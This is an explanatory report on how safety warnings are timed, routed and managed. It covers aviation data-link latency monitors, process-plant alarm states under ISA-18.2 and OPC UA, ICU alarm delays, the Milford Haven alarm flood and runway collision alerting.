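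In April 2018, North Atlantic authorities asked for much wider use of the message latency monitor. Under *CPDLC Uplink Message Latency Monitor Function* (2018), a bulletin from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, controllers send every connected aircraft a maximum message delay when it enters their airspace. The bulletin's stated reason is that communication standards for closer spacing between aircraft require the aircraft to flag old messages. The 2017 incidents may well have added urgency.

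The monitor handles late messages differently on Airbus and Boeing aircraft. On Airbus aircraft, it rejects a late message without showing it to the crew and sends an error to the controller. The crew cannot act on the message, but they also do not know that anyone tried to reach them. On Boeing aircraft, it displays the message with an indication that it is late, and the crew must not act on it until the controller has clarified it by voice. This relies on the crew to notice the indication and follow the procedure.

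ICAO also says that some aircraft have a deficient version of the monitor and some have none. Controllers cannot tailor the message to each aircraft type, so they send it to every aircraft. Crews must reply with a positive acknowledgement even if their aircraft has no monitor, because otherwise the exchange would stay open. The controller therefore gets the same ROGER whether or not the aircraft is protected. Crews without a monitor are supposed to add "TIMER NOT AVAILABLE", but the controller then relies on them to know their equipment and remember the extra text. On some aircraft, the pilots also have to enter the limit by hand.

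It is therefore better for the network to stop old messages too, so that the network and the aircraft can each catch late messages the other misses. An ICAO manual quoted by Albright suggests that air traffic services require this in their contracts with communication providers when they serve aircraft without a monitor. Iridium planned a fix of this kind on the ground side after the 2017 incidents, and Albright reports that the problem has since been fixed.

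### How quickly an exchange must finish

To space aircraft more closely, controllers need some assurance about how long a message and its answer will take. ICAO's required communication performance (RCP) specifications provide this. Under RCP 240, the whole exchange between controller and crew should finish within 240 seconds, and under RCP 400, within 400 seconds. These limits are meant to hold for nearly all exchanges, so a typical one has to be much faster.

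The measured time includes human steps as well as network delivery. For example, a controller might take 20 seconds to compose an instruction, the network 15 seconds to deliver it, the crew 50 seconds to answer, the network another 15 seconds to return the answer and the controller 10 seconds to read it. The total is 110 seconds, which meets both RCP 240 and RCP 400. If a satellite problem lengthens delivery of the instruction to 150 seconds, the total becomes 245 seconds, which exceeds RCP 240 but meets RCP 400. The crew is not at fault, because it answered in 50 seconds and the manual that Albright quotes expects crews to be able to respond within one minute under RCP 240. Monitoring agencies examine the technical and human parts of the delay separately, so they can tell a slow network from slow crews.

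An airliner flying at 480 knots travels 32 nautical miles in 240 seconds and about 53 in 400. Delays of that length are acceptable for arranging a climb between aircraft that are far apart over an ocean, but they are too long to help two aircraft about to collide. Twenty seconds before the Potomac collision, the helicopter and the jet were about one nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots. If a controller had sent a message at that moment over the European data link and it had been lost, the controller would not have learned of the loss until 20 seconds after the collision.

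Apart from the problem of speed, data link competes for pilots' visual attention, which EUROCONTROL's guidance lists among the human-factors issues of data link. A crew trying to spot another aircraft should not have to look down at a screen. The system also allows only one open exchange of the same type with an aircraft at a time. If a controller has sent a climb instruction and needs to change it before the crew answers, the controller should use voice, according to the guidance. On-board collision-avoidance equipment gives its advice without waiting for a controller.

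The rule against urgent data link messages has exceptions. FAA's *ENR 7.2 Data Link Procedures*, which covers US oceanic airspace, lists an instruction to turn immediately. In the FAA's instructions to controllers, data link is the primary means of communication for connected aircraft beyond the range of ordinary voice radio, and the message set also includes urgent instructions to stop a climb or descent. EASA's list for European equipment contains none of these. The difference makes sense because a text that may take a minute or more is better than nothing when no faster channel is available.

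Even there, the FAA requires a voice backup, such as long-range radio or a satellite phone link. Before entering oceanic airspace, crews must also request a check of the selective-calling system, which lets a ground station alert a specific aircraft to a radio call. The check tests the backup while the crew can still report a failure by other means.

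## How a process-plant alarm is acknowledged and cleared

A process-plant alarm system tracks separately whether the abnormal condition exists now and whether an operator has acknowledged it. It needs to track both because the pressure or level behind the alarm may stay dangerous after the operator has answered, or return to normal before anyone has looked. An alarm therefore cannot close just because the operator answers, as a data link exchange between a controller and a crew does when the crew answers.

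ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm standard, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, define the resulting alarm states. Part 9 of the OPC Foundation's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025), an openly published specification, covers the messages between an alarm server, the program that holds the state of every alarm, and its clients, such as operators' consoles. The specification's alarm model follows both standards, according to its international edition, IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2026).

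### The states of an alarm

An alarm is normal when the alarm condition is absent and the operator has nothing to acknowledge. It becomes unacknowledged when the condition appears and acknowledged when the operator responds. If the condition then goes away, the alarm returns to normal.

If the alarm condition goes away before the operator responds, the alarm is "returned to normal but unacknowledged". It stays on the display so the operator learns that something happened. In PyAutomation, an industrial software package, such an alarm becomes normal once the operator acknowledges it, and goes back to unacknowledged if the condition recurs.

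Some alarms also latch, meaning they stay in alarm after the condition has gone until an operator resets them. The OPC Foundation's *4 Concepts* suggests this for alarms that call for a physical inspection. For example, high pressure may have damaged a seal even if the reading has since returned to normal. The server refuses a reset while the condition is present or the alarm needs acknowledgement.

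### A pressure alarm, minute by minute

Suppose a vessel has a high-pressure alarm that is raised at 10 bar and clears when the pressure falls below 9.6 bar. The gap stops small fluctuations around the limit from raising the alarm repeatedly. The times in the table are illustrative. The horn and display follow the ISA-18.2 recommendations reproduced in *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a guide by Siemens, which makes control systems.

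| Time | What happens | State | Horn | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The pressure is 8 bar | Normal | Silent | No alarm colour or symbol |
| 14:02 | The pressure passes 10 bar | Unacknowledged | Sounds | Colour and symbol, blinking |
| 14:03 | The operator acknowledges | Acknowledged | Stops | Colour and symbol, steady |
| 14:07 | The pressure falls below 9.6 bar | Normal | Silent | No alarm colour or symbol |
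| 14:15 | The pressure passes 10 bar while the operator is away | Unacknowledged | Sounds | Colour and symbol, blinking |
| 14:16 | The pressure falls below 9.6 bar | Returned to normal, unacknowledged | Stops | A mixture of normal and alarm indications, perhaps blinking |
| 14:18 | The pressure passes 10 bar again | Unacknowledged | Sounds | Colour and symbol, blinking |
| 14:19 | The operator returns and acknowledges | Acknowledged | Stops | Colour and symbol, steady |

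At 14:16 the horn stops on its own. An operator who returns at 14:17 can learn of the alarm only from the display. The display needs a symbol as well as a colour because, according to Siemens, 8 to 12% of men are colour-blind.

By 14:19 the pressure has risen twice in the operator's absence, but the console may not make this obvious. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.2 Server maintains current state only* describes a server that keeps only the alarm's current state, so the operator sees one alarm, acknowledges it once, and has to look in the alarm log to find the rise at 14:15. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.3 Server maintains previous states* describes a server that keeps each unacknowledged rise as a separate entry, called a branch, so the operator has to acknowledge both. Systems with strict safety rules sometimes require this. Acknowledging both is more work, but two rises within three minutes may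 mean that something is cycling, such as a relief valve that keeps opening and closing. Servers do not have to support branches, so a plant that wants them has to ask for them.

### Hiding an alarm

Siemens reports that in many control rooms, more than half of the long-standing alarms are for motors that are not running. Operators need a way to clear these alarms from the screen, and the standards provide three, each meant for different people or systems.

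| State | Who sets it | When it ends | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelved | The operator, usually for a nuisance alarm | After a set time, or when the alarm clears | Who shelved it, when, for how long and preferably why |
| Suppressed by design | The control software, for example when a pump is shut down | When the equipment leaves that state | Each time the software hid or restored it |
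| Out of service | Maintenance staff, for example while they replace a sensor | When somebody puts it back in service | Who removed it, when and why, and what replaces it meanwhile |

In all three states, the server keeps evaluating the alarm, and only the display omits it. If the pressure is high when maintenance staff put the alarm back in service, the server reports it at once. Disabling an alarm is more drastic because the server sends no notifications about it. ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 have dropped this option, and the OPC Foundation keeps it for older systems but recommends against using it.

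Timed shelving hides an alarm for a fixed period, however often it rises and clears. One-shot shelving hides it until it next clears. An operator can also apply one-shot shelving to an inactive alarm, which hides its next occurrence. This is convenient for the low-level alarm on a tank that is about to be emptied, but on a tank in normal use it would hide the first real warning.

A server that restarts may lose its record of which alarms operators had acknowledged or shelved (hidden). The OPC Foundation requires the server to treat any alarm whose status is uncertain as unacknowledged and visible. Operators may then have to acknowledge or shelve some alarms again, but this is a minor inconvenience compared with losing a real alarm.

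### Acknowledge, Confirm and the identifier

An operator who has acknowledged a high-temperature alarm on a motor reduces the load and then sends Confirm to report this. If the server requires both acknowledgement and confirmation, the alarm stays on the list until the operator confirms it, even if the temperature has already returned to normal by itself.

A server may acknowledge an alarm automatically when the condition disappears or when the operator acknowledges a related alarm, so "acknowledged" does not always mean that a person noticed it. In the pressure example, automatic acknowledgement would have removed the 14:15 rise from the display at 14:16, which is a good reason to turn off automatic acknowledgement for safety alarms. Confirmation can also be automatic. In the OPC Foundation's example with branches, the server confirms one occurrence because the operator has already confirmed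 an earlier one.

Confirm is also optional. *Alarms and Conditions*, the documentation for the control-room software WinCC OA, lists Acknowledge as the only alarm command the server accepts from OPC UA clients. A plant that wants a record of corrective actions therefore cannot assume that every product provides one.

Each time an alarm changes state, the server sends a notification with a new identifier. An Acknowledge command must include the identifier of the notification the operator is acknowledging.

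Suppose the operator in the pressure example comes back just before 14:18 and acknowledges the alarm that has returned to normal, but the network delays the command by two seconds. By the time it arrives, the pressure has passed 10 bar again. If the command identified only the high-pressure alarm in general, it would silence the new alarm before anybody had seen it. Because the command carries the earlier alarm's identifier, the new alarm keeps sounding. A server with branches applies the acknowledgement to the earlier rise in pressure, and a server that no longer recognises the identifier should reject the command with an error.

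The acknowledgement can also fail to reach the equipment that raised the alarm. According to *Alarms via OPC UA Server*, the documentation for PLCnext industrial controllers, the server reports an alarm as acknowledged only after the alarm's source has processed the request. A console should wait for that report before it changes its display. Otherwise it could show a steady symbol for an alarm that the controller still treats as unacknowledged.

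If a plant has a backup server, both servers must use the same identifier for the same event. An operator can then acknowledge an alarm through the backup even if the main server sent the notification.

### Recovering after a lost connection

A console that connects to an alarm server receives only the changes that happen after it connects, so its alarm list can be wrong after an outage. Suppose a console shows a pressure alarm and an acknowledged level alarm when it loses its connection at 14:30. While it is disconnected, the level returns to normal and a temperature alarm goes off. When the console reconnects at 14:36, it still shows the level alarm, which has cleared, and is missing the temperature alarm.

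To correct the list, the console requests a refresh:

1. The server sends a message that marks the start of the refresh, and the console flags every alarm on its list as suspect.
2. The server sends every alarm that still needs attention, here the pressure and temperature alarms. The console removes the flag from the pressure alarm and adds the temperature alarm.
3. If another alarm rises in the meantime, the server may send it among the others, and the console adds it without a flag.
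4. The server sends a message that marks the end of the refresh. The console deletes any alarm that is still suspect, here the level alarm.

Alarms that the server resends keep their original identifiers, so the operator can acknowledge them as usual. If an alarm changes during the refresh, the server may send both the old and new states, and the console must not overwrite the new state with the old one.

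A refresh restores the current state but does not replay what the console missed. If an alarm activated at 14:31, another operator acknowledged it, and it cleared by 14:35, the refresh will not include it. Anyone investigating the outage needs the alarm log.

A console may also miss alarms without losing its connection, for example when so many arrive that the server's queue overflows. The server must then send a message that a refresh is required, which the console's filters cannot block. If the server loses contact with the equipment below it, it reports a communication error for the affected values and raises a separate alarm about the failure. Without these measures, the console could keep showing old values that look normal.

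### Mass acknowledgement, shared silence and forgotten alarms

An operator facing 30 blinking alarms and a loud horn may acknowledge all of them just to stop the noise. All 30 then show the same steady symbol, including the one that needs immediate action. A separate Silence command stops the horn but leaves the alarms blinking, so the operator can acknowledge them one at a time.

The Acknowledge command doesn't prevent a console from sending 30 acknowledgements in a second, so the console's design matters too. Siemens describes a control system that can require the operator to enter a comment before acknowledging an alarm. This makes mass acknowledgement difficult, but it takes time during an emergency, and a hurried operator may simply type a full stop. Requiring a comment probably makes sense only for a few critical alarms. Another option is a re-alarm timer, which requires no typing.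 If the condition persists beyond a set time, the server treats the alarm as new, so the horn sounds and the symbol blinks again. The server can also count these repeats, and some systems use the count to raise the alarm's priority.

The OPC Foundation requires the Silence command to silence an alarm on every screen that reports it, and acknowledging an alarm silences it too. This is sensible for two screens on the same desk, but if an engineer silences an alarm from an office, the horn also stops for the operator who is supposed to respond. That operator's screen keeps blinking after a Silence command but stops after an acknowledgement. A plant can avoid this by dividing alarms into areas of responsibility and letting only the responsible console silence or acknowledge them, while other screens still display them. If the server keeps audit records, staff can check afterwards who sent each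 command.

Operators also forget alarms they have shelved. A server can set a maximum shelving time and reject requests for longer periods, but this limit is optional. Without it, an alarm under one-shot shelving can stay hidden indefinitely if its condition never clears.

The limit also has to fit the time budget. In the tank example from the first section, the horn must sound within six minutes of the level passing the alarm point. If an operator shelves that alarm for 30 minutes and the level passes the alarm point during the first 24, the alarm reappears too late for anyone to close the valve by hand. Operators should not be able to shelve an alarm like this unless another alarm or a person is monitoring the level.

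Shelving and acknowledgement are separate states, so an alarm that the operator acknowledged before shelving could reappear on time but only as a steady symbol with no horn. If the alarm is still active when shelving ends, it would be safer for the server to treat it as new.

According to Siemens, systems that support shelving must also provide a list of all shelved alarms. The list is especially useful at a shift change, when the person who shelved an alarm goes home. Before an explosion killed 15 people at the Texas City refinery in the United States, the operator coming on shift received a three-line logbook entry. Reviewing the shelved and out-of-service alarms at each handover takes a few minutes. Out-of-service alarms need this check most, because the specification provides no timer to return them to service.

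## What is gained and lost by delaying, filtering and batching

Operators shelve alarms, or acknowledge 30 at once, largely because so many need no action. Designers can remove some of these alarms before they reach anyone, for example by having the system wait a few seconds to see whether the condition lasts. But this also delays the alarms that do need action, which leaves less time to respond to them.

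### Delays and deadbands on a noisy signal

A basic alarm typically consists of a set point plus an on-delay, an off-delay, a deadband or some combination of them (Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2019, *Applying alarm management*). An on-delay raises the alarm only after the reading has stayed past the set point for a given time, and an off-delay clears it only after the reading has been back on the safe side for a given time. A deadband is a gap between the raising and clearing values, like the 0.4 bar in the previous section's pressure example.

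Suppose a vessel has a high-pressure alarm at 10 bar and a gauge that reads every five seconds. The pressure is rising slowly, but the readings fluctuate. Starting at second 0, they are 9.7, 10.1, 9.8, 10.2, 9.9, 10.1, 10.3, 9.8, 10.2, 10.4, 10.3, 10.5 and 10.6. They then stay above 10 until the operator relieves the pressure, and from second 90 they hold at 9.7. In the table, a ten-second delay means three readings in a row.

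| Setting | Alarms raised | First alarm | Last alarm clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Second 5 | Second 90 |
| On-delay of 10 seconds | 1 | Second 50 | Second 90 |
| Off-delay of 10 seconds | 1 | Second 5 | Second 100 |
| Deadband of 0.4 bar | 1 | Second 5 | Not while the pressure stays at 9.7 |

All three settings reduce four alarms to one, but only the on-delay makes the operator wait for it. Every dip below 10 bar restarts its ten-second timer, so the alarm sounds 45 seconds after the first high reading. A designer who subtracts only ten seconds from the time budget for this alarm will overestimate the time left to respond.

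The off-delay and the deadband make the alarm last longer. With the deadband, the alarm stays on the screen at 9.7 bar, where the pressure may be acceptable, and adds to the long-standing alarms that operators learn to ignore. Both settings can also merge two separate events into one alarm if the second begins before the first has cleared. Only the on-delay stops a single false spike from raising an alarm.

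Averaging the readings also smooths the signal, but the delay it adds depends on how far the pressure moves. If the alarm uses the average of the last six readings and the pressure jumps from a steady 8 bar to 11, the average passes 10 bar on the fifth high reading, 20 seconds after the first. If the pressure jumps to 20 bar, the average passes 10 bar on the second high reading, after five seconds. An on-delay would impose the same wait in both cases, so averaging is the better choice where the danger comes from large jumps. Some monitors use both, and the two waits add up.

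### Delays in intensive care

Hospitals have studied alarm delays more than most industries have, because most of their alarms need no response. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, cites earlier observational studies in which 72 to 99% of patient monitor alarms needed no action or had no clinical relevance.

Görges (2011), in *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care*, reprints a study he and two colleagues published in 2009. An observer spent 200 hours in the rooms of 22 ventilated patients in a medical intensive care unit in Utah, usually with a different patient each day, and logged every alarm, how long it lasted, who was in the room and what they did. The researchers called an alarm effective if a qualified member of staff acted on it within five minutes of its end, and ineffective if no qualified person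 came. They called it ignored if a qualified person was present but did nothing about it, or silenced it from the nursing station without acting.

The observer recorded 1,214 alarms, about six an hour. Only 23% were effective, and most of those concerned equipment, such as an infusion pump that needed restarting. Only 5% of all alarms led to an action on the patient. Half of the alarms lasted 17 seconds or less, so a short delay looked promising. The researchers calculated that an on-delay of 14 seconds would have removed 51% of the 934 ineffective or ignored alarms, and a delay of 19 seconds 67%. They also proposed equipment that would detect washing, repositioning, mouth care and airway suctioning, since these tasks set off many ventilator alarms. This would have reduced the remaining alarms only from about 307 to 274, so nearly all of the benefit would have come from the delay.

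The study calculated the effect of a delay from recorded durations, without actually delaying any alarms. It therefore cannot show whether staff would have responded faster to the remaining alarms, or whether any patient would have been harmed. The percentages count only alarms that nobody acted on, but a delay would also remove short alarms that had brought a nurse to the bed. Some of the alarms that nobody acted on may also have needed action, particularly those that no qualified person came to check. The observer worked only in the daytime, in one unit.

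Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, suggests that the delay might be safe if alarms for a stopped heart or stopped breathing still sounded immediately. Staff in the Utah study acted on 83% of infusion-pump alarms but only 5% of those from pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, so delaying oximeter alarms would be much more useful than delaying pump alarms.

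Later studies have mostly tested the oximeter. In a Mayo Clinic neonatal unit, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, changed the settings in steps and counted the low-priority oxygen alarms that stopped by themselves. At the start, there were 14 of these alarms per patient per hour. Widening the alarm limits reduced this to 10, and lengthening the delay before a low-oxygen alarm from 10 to 20 seconds reduced it to 6. The infants spent about half their time in the target oxygen range both before and after the project, so there was no sign that the changes worsened their oxygen control.

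That is encouraging, but the project compared one month with another, without randomisation. When the unit kept the longer delay and added a new sensor, the rate rose to 8, which suggests that differences of a few alarms an hour can arise by chance or from a different mix of patients. Cutting the alarms by more than half had no clear effect on the slow responses it was meant to prevent. In the staff survey, the share who had witnessed a slow response to an urgent situation because of alarm fatigue was 37% before the project and 34% after it, a difference that could easily be chance.

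Lowering the alarm limit can reduce alarms more than lengthening the delay. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* simulated low-oxygen alarms using 94,575 hours of monitoring from general wards. With the limit at 85%, lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds reduced the expected alarms from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day. With a 20-second delay, lowering the limit from 89% to 85% reduced them from 28.8 to 4.8. However, a patient who settles at 87% never triggers an alarm set at 85%, whereas a delay only makes the alarm late.

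The share of alarms that a delay removes also depends on the signal. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that adding ten seconds of delay would remove up to 55% of slow-heartbeat alarms but only 11% of low-pressure alarms from an arm cuff. The cuff measures at intervals, so a low reading probably stands until the next measurement, even if the pressure was low only briefly.

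Some clinicians have reason to shorten the delay. *Characterization of respiratory compromise and the potential clinical utility of capnography* describes a study of patients waking from anaesthesia, in which investigators cut the delay on the alert for stopped breathing from 30 seconds to 10 to detect sleep apnoea. It acknowledges that the 30-second default would probably have produced fewer alerts. A delay is easier to justify when something else acts during the wait. In *Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control*, Warakomska, Bachman and Wilinska (2019) ran a randomised crossover trial in infants whose oxygen supply was adjusted automatically, reasoning that this could let staff relax the alarm settings without compromising safety.

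Randomised evidence of this kind is scarce. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026), a review of 13 publications, concluded that the lasting benefit of such programmes remains uncertain, with little direct evidence on how well staff watch over their patients afterwards. It seems well established that delays of 10 to 20 seconds remove many alarms, but not that this makes patients safer.

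### How many alarms are too many

ISA-18.2 gives benchmarks for the average load on one operator. About six alarms an hour, or one every ten minutes, is very likely to be acceptable, and about 12 an hour is the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood. By a common convention, the flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The standard also suggests that only about 5% of alarms should have high priority.

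At the long-run average rates, an operator has five to ten minutes per alarm, roughly the time Bridges allows for a response. During an alarm flood, the operator has less than a minute per alarm. The averages can hide floods, because a plant with 100 alarms in one hour and none for the rest of the day averages about four an hour.

The Utah hospital unit had one nurse for every two patients and six alarms an hour in each room. Each nurse therefore faced 12 alarms an hour, the maximum in the control-room benchmarks, on top of the physical work of nursing.

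Delaying alarms does little to reduce an alarm flood, because most of the alarms in a flood are real and lasting. If a compressor stops, the flow falls, pressures change and temperatures drift, and each of these changes may raise several alarms. Operators can then receive hundreds of correct alarms and still not know what is wrong.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve at the outlet of one vessel stayed shut while operators kept pumping liquid into it. The vessel overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, which were meant to carry gas. A drum on that line filled too, and a pipe at its outlet broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded some five hours after the storm disturbed the refinery, injuring 26 people.

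Two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms equally, each would have faced more than 12 times the rate that ISA-18.2 now defines as a flood. The great majority of the alarms in the control system had high priority, including many that only gave information, so the operators could not use priority to choose between them.

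The operators needed to find out where the liquid was going. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that the control system showed the shut valve as open and that the screens did not provide the necessary overview of the process. An overview might have let the operators compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out, which would have revealed the blockage despite the wrong valve indication. Instead, they had to search separate screens for the cause while acknowledging alarms.

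Fewer alarms alone might not have been enough, because the valve indication would still have been false. HSE also lists poor maintenance, an unassessed modification of the plant and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. But the flood of alarms took away the time operators needed to question what they saw. A rule that a sustained flood is a reason to shut the unit down would have let them act without a diagnosis.

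### The arithmetic of a digest

Batching interrupts the recipient less often by collecting warnings and delivering them together. If warnings arise at random moments, a digest sent every T minutes delays each one by T/2 minutes on average and by up to T minutes, plus the time the recipient takes to read the digest.

In the tank example from the first section, an immediate alarm lets a worker stop the flow at minute 11, four minutes before the overflow. If the warning arrives in a digest that takes one minute to read, the worker can prevent the overflow only if the warning has waited less than three minutes.

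| Digest every | Average wait | Longest wait | Flow stops, on average | Flow stops, at the latest | Chance of stopping it before the overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | Minute 14.5 | Minute 17 | 60% |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | Minute 27 | Minute 42 | 10% |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | Minute 42 | Minute 72 | 5% |

With a five-minute digest, the average wait is short enough to meet the deadline, but two in five warnings still miss it. The time budget for a safety warning should therefore be compared with the longest wait. Here, the longest interval that always meets the deadline is three minutes, which is the spare time minus the reading time.

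A faster response allows some batching. If the operator can close the valve from the control room in one minute instead of sending someone, which takes five, the five-minute digest always arrives in time. The 30-minute digest still succeeds only 23% of the time, and the 60-minute digest 12%.

One minute is an optimistic estimate for reading the longer digests, because they contain more alarms. At 12 alarms an hour, a 60-minute digest has 12 entries. If each takes 20 seconds to read and the tank alarm is last, reading alone uses all four spare minutes. Sorting by deadline helps if the software knows the deadlines.

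Digests are still suitable for slow problems. If a sensor needs recalibrating within a week, a daily digest delays the warning by at most one of those seven days. A reader who sees five similar warnings together may also notice a fault they would miss if the warnings arrived separately.

### Urgent and routine channels

Most systems that batch warnings therefore have a second channel that delivers urgent ones immediately. According to Alford and colleagues, ISA-18.2 uses "alert" for a notification that falls short of an alarm, for example because it does not require a timely response. Of the two, only alerts can go into a digest.

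The channel for a warning should depend on how soon someone must act, which is not quite the same as severity. Corrosion that could destroy a vessel in two years is severe but can wait for tomorrow's digest, while a small spill that will start in ten minutes cannot. A system that chooses the channel from a single severity label will probably send one of these warnings through the wrong channel.

Grouping alarms by cause reduces the number of messages without holding any back. When a compressor stops, the operator sees one entry for the compressor, with the 20 resulting alarms listed underneath. A related technique, first-out alarming, marks the first alarm in a group because it is often closest to the cause. However, grouping can hide an unrelated fault that occurs at the same time. If a nearby pump starts leaking just after the compressor stops, the software may list the leak's low-pressure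 alarm under the compressor, where the operator is unlikely to look for it.

A wrong label defeats both measures. Suppose the software marks one urgent warning in 50 as routine, and routine warnings go into a 30-minute digest. For warnings like the one from the tank, 90% of the mislabelled ones would arrive too late. That is 1.8% of all urgent warnings, however fast the urgent channel is. If a group takes its label from its first alarm, and that alarm is wrongly marked routine, the urgent alarms that follow stay hidden even if they are labelled correctly.

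Marking every warning urgent does not work, as Milford Haven showed. It is safer to give a group of alarms the priority of its most urgent one, and to sound the horn again when a more urgent alarm joins the group. The software should also recheck routine warnings while they wait for the digest, so that it can send one early if the condition worsens. It should send warnings it cannot classify to the urgent channel, unless there are so many that they would swamp it.

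### Suppression by design

Alford and colleagues illustrate suppression by design with a system that stores purified water at 70°C and heats it to 85°C every night to kill bacteria. During storage at 70°C, the high-temperature alarm is set at 75°C. While the water heats up, the system suppresses this alarm, which would otherwise sound every night. Once the water is holding at 85°C, the system turns the alarm back on with a set point of 95°C.

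Suppressing the alarm during heating leaves a gap in protection. If the heater sticks on at full power before the system moves to its next state, this alarm will not report it. A designer could close the gap by keeping the alarm active at 95°C during heating. A time limit on the heating state would also help, because the alarm stays suppressed until the system leaves that state. Alford and colleagues recommend reserving such logic for situations that need it, since it adds complexity and cost.

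Aircraft designers accept a similar gap during take-off. US certification rules for large airliners require designers to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. On the Airbus A320, the warning computer holds back many lower-priority alerts from 80 knots until the aircraft is 1,500 feet up. The screen shows "T.O. INHIBIT" so the crew knows that alerts are being suppressed. An engine-fire warning still comes through. If the fault behind a suppressed alert is still present when the inhibition ends, the crew gets the alert then.

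The argument for delaying alerts about minor faults during take-off is that they could prompt pilots to brake when continuing would be much safer, or distract them while they are flying close to the ground. Pilots have only a few seconds in which they can still abandon the take-off. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 72 metres a second, so it uses up 144 metres of runway while they spend two seconds reading a message. Above a calculated decision speed, they may not be able to stop before the runway ends. They can do nothing useful about most minor faults until the aircraft is climbing.

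Designers who delay warnings during takeoff must judge years in advance which faults can wait. A crew that might have stopped safely at 90 knots will sometimes take off with a fault, and a minor fault may be the first sign of something worse. For most airliner systems the delay still seems worthwhile, because a needless high-speed stop is a known danger and the crew gets the information a minute or so later.

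Inhibition also depends on the aircraft detecting correctly whether it is on the ground or in the air. In August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 took off from Madrid with its flaps retracted and crashed, killing 154 people. A warning that is disabled in flight by design should have sounded on the ground, but did not. Spanish investigators could not establish why it failed, but they suspected a relay that signals to several systems whether the aircraft is airborne. Before the flight, a probe heater that should work only in the air had been running on the ground, and mechanics had responded by switching it off.

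## Who receives a warning, and what happens when nobody answers

A warning can go directly to whoever can act on the hazard, through an intermediary who passes it on, or to everyone in range. For a gas leak at a chemical plant, these routes could be an alarm in front of the operator who can close the valve, a call to a control room that then radios the operator, and a siren across the site. The direct route is the fastest, but the sender must know in advance who can act. An intermediary can check the warning and coordinate several people, but this takes time, and the intermediary may be busy or absent. A broadcast reaches people the sender could not have listed, but the sender usually gets no replies.

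### Runway alerts that go through the tower

At 44 US airports, surveillance systems track aircraft and vehicles on the ground and alert controllers to possible runway collisions, according to the Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2024), written for the FAA. The controller then has to warn the crew by radio.

Suppose the tower alert sounds 15 seconds before a landing aircraft would hit a vehicle. The controller takes three seconds to see which aircraft is in danger, waits two seconds for a pause on the frequency and speaks for four. The crew takes another two seconds to react. That leaves four seconds to avoid the collision, and at 140 knots the aircraft has covered almost 800 metres since the alert. If the alert had sounded in the cockpit at the same moment, the crew would have had 13 seconds left after reacting.

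Relaying a warning through the tower can work. At New York's JFK airport in January 2023, an American Airlines aircraft crossed a runway while a Delta jet was taking off on it. An alert in the tower prompted the controller to stop the Delta crew, who braked hard and avoided a collision. *A runway collision warning system for pilots stalled at the FAA* lists the incident among a series of serious close calls. The FAA has since also tried to prevent such crossings, with November 2026 guidance that recommends callouts when charter and shared-ownership crews cross a runway, according to AIN's *FAA Recommends Runway Crossing Callouts for Part 135 and 91K Operators* (2026).

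The tower in Austin, Texas, had no surveillance system of this kind. Three weeks after the JFK incident, fog there hid a Southwest jet on the runway from the controller, who had cleared a FedEx aircraft to land on the same runway. The FedEx pilot saw the outline of the jet's wing at the last moment and pulled up. Honeywell later re-created the approach in a test flight of its cockpit alerting system, SURF-A. According to AviationPros' *This New Tech Could Help Prevent Future Runway Crashes*, the system could have given the pilots an extra 28 seconds. Even half that time would have been valuable, though the figure comes from the vendor's test of its own product.

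LaGuardia airport in New York did have a tower system when a landing aircraft hit a fire truck on 22 March 2026, killing both pilots. The NTSB chair said the system gave no alert because vehicles close together near the runway were "merging and unmerging". The controller had cleared the truck to cross 12 seconds before the aircraft touched down. The truck's wheels were already entering the runway when he began calling for it to stop, and it is unclear whether its crew heard him. Red lights in the pavement, which warn drivers directly, had apparently come on, so the driver would have faced a red light while having the controller's permission to cross.

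SURF-A would probably not have helped at LaGuardia, since it relies on transponders and the truck had none. Cockpit alerts also need precise positions, and the FAA's committee recommended adding ground equipment where necessary to provide them. Cockpit alerts are faster than tower alerts but can miss some of the same hazards.

In 2000, the NTSB asked the FAA to require all airports with scheduled passenger service to have systems that warn flight crews directly. It later described this as its oldest open recommendation on runway incursions. In 2024, the FAA's committee supported requiring collision alerts on newly built aircraft once the technical standards exist. For existing aircraft, it supported only encouraging airlines to add the alerts. According to Honeywell Aerospace, SURF-A alerts pilots about 30 and 15 seconds before impact, and FAA certification should begin in late 2026. *3 Phoenix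 Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles* (Daleo, 2026) reports plans for trials with the vehicles that such a system is most likely to miss.

Meanwhile, the FAA has been expanding the use of warnings relayed by controllers. AirPro News' *FAA Activates 100th Surface Awareness Initiative System* (2026) reports that controllers at 100 of a planned 220 airports now have a simpler display of ground traffic.

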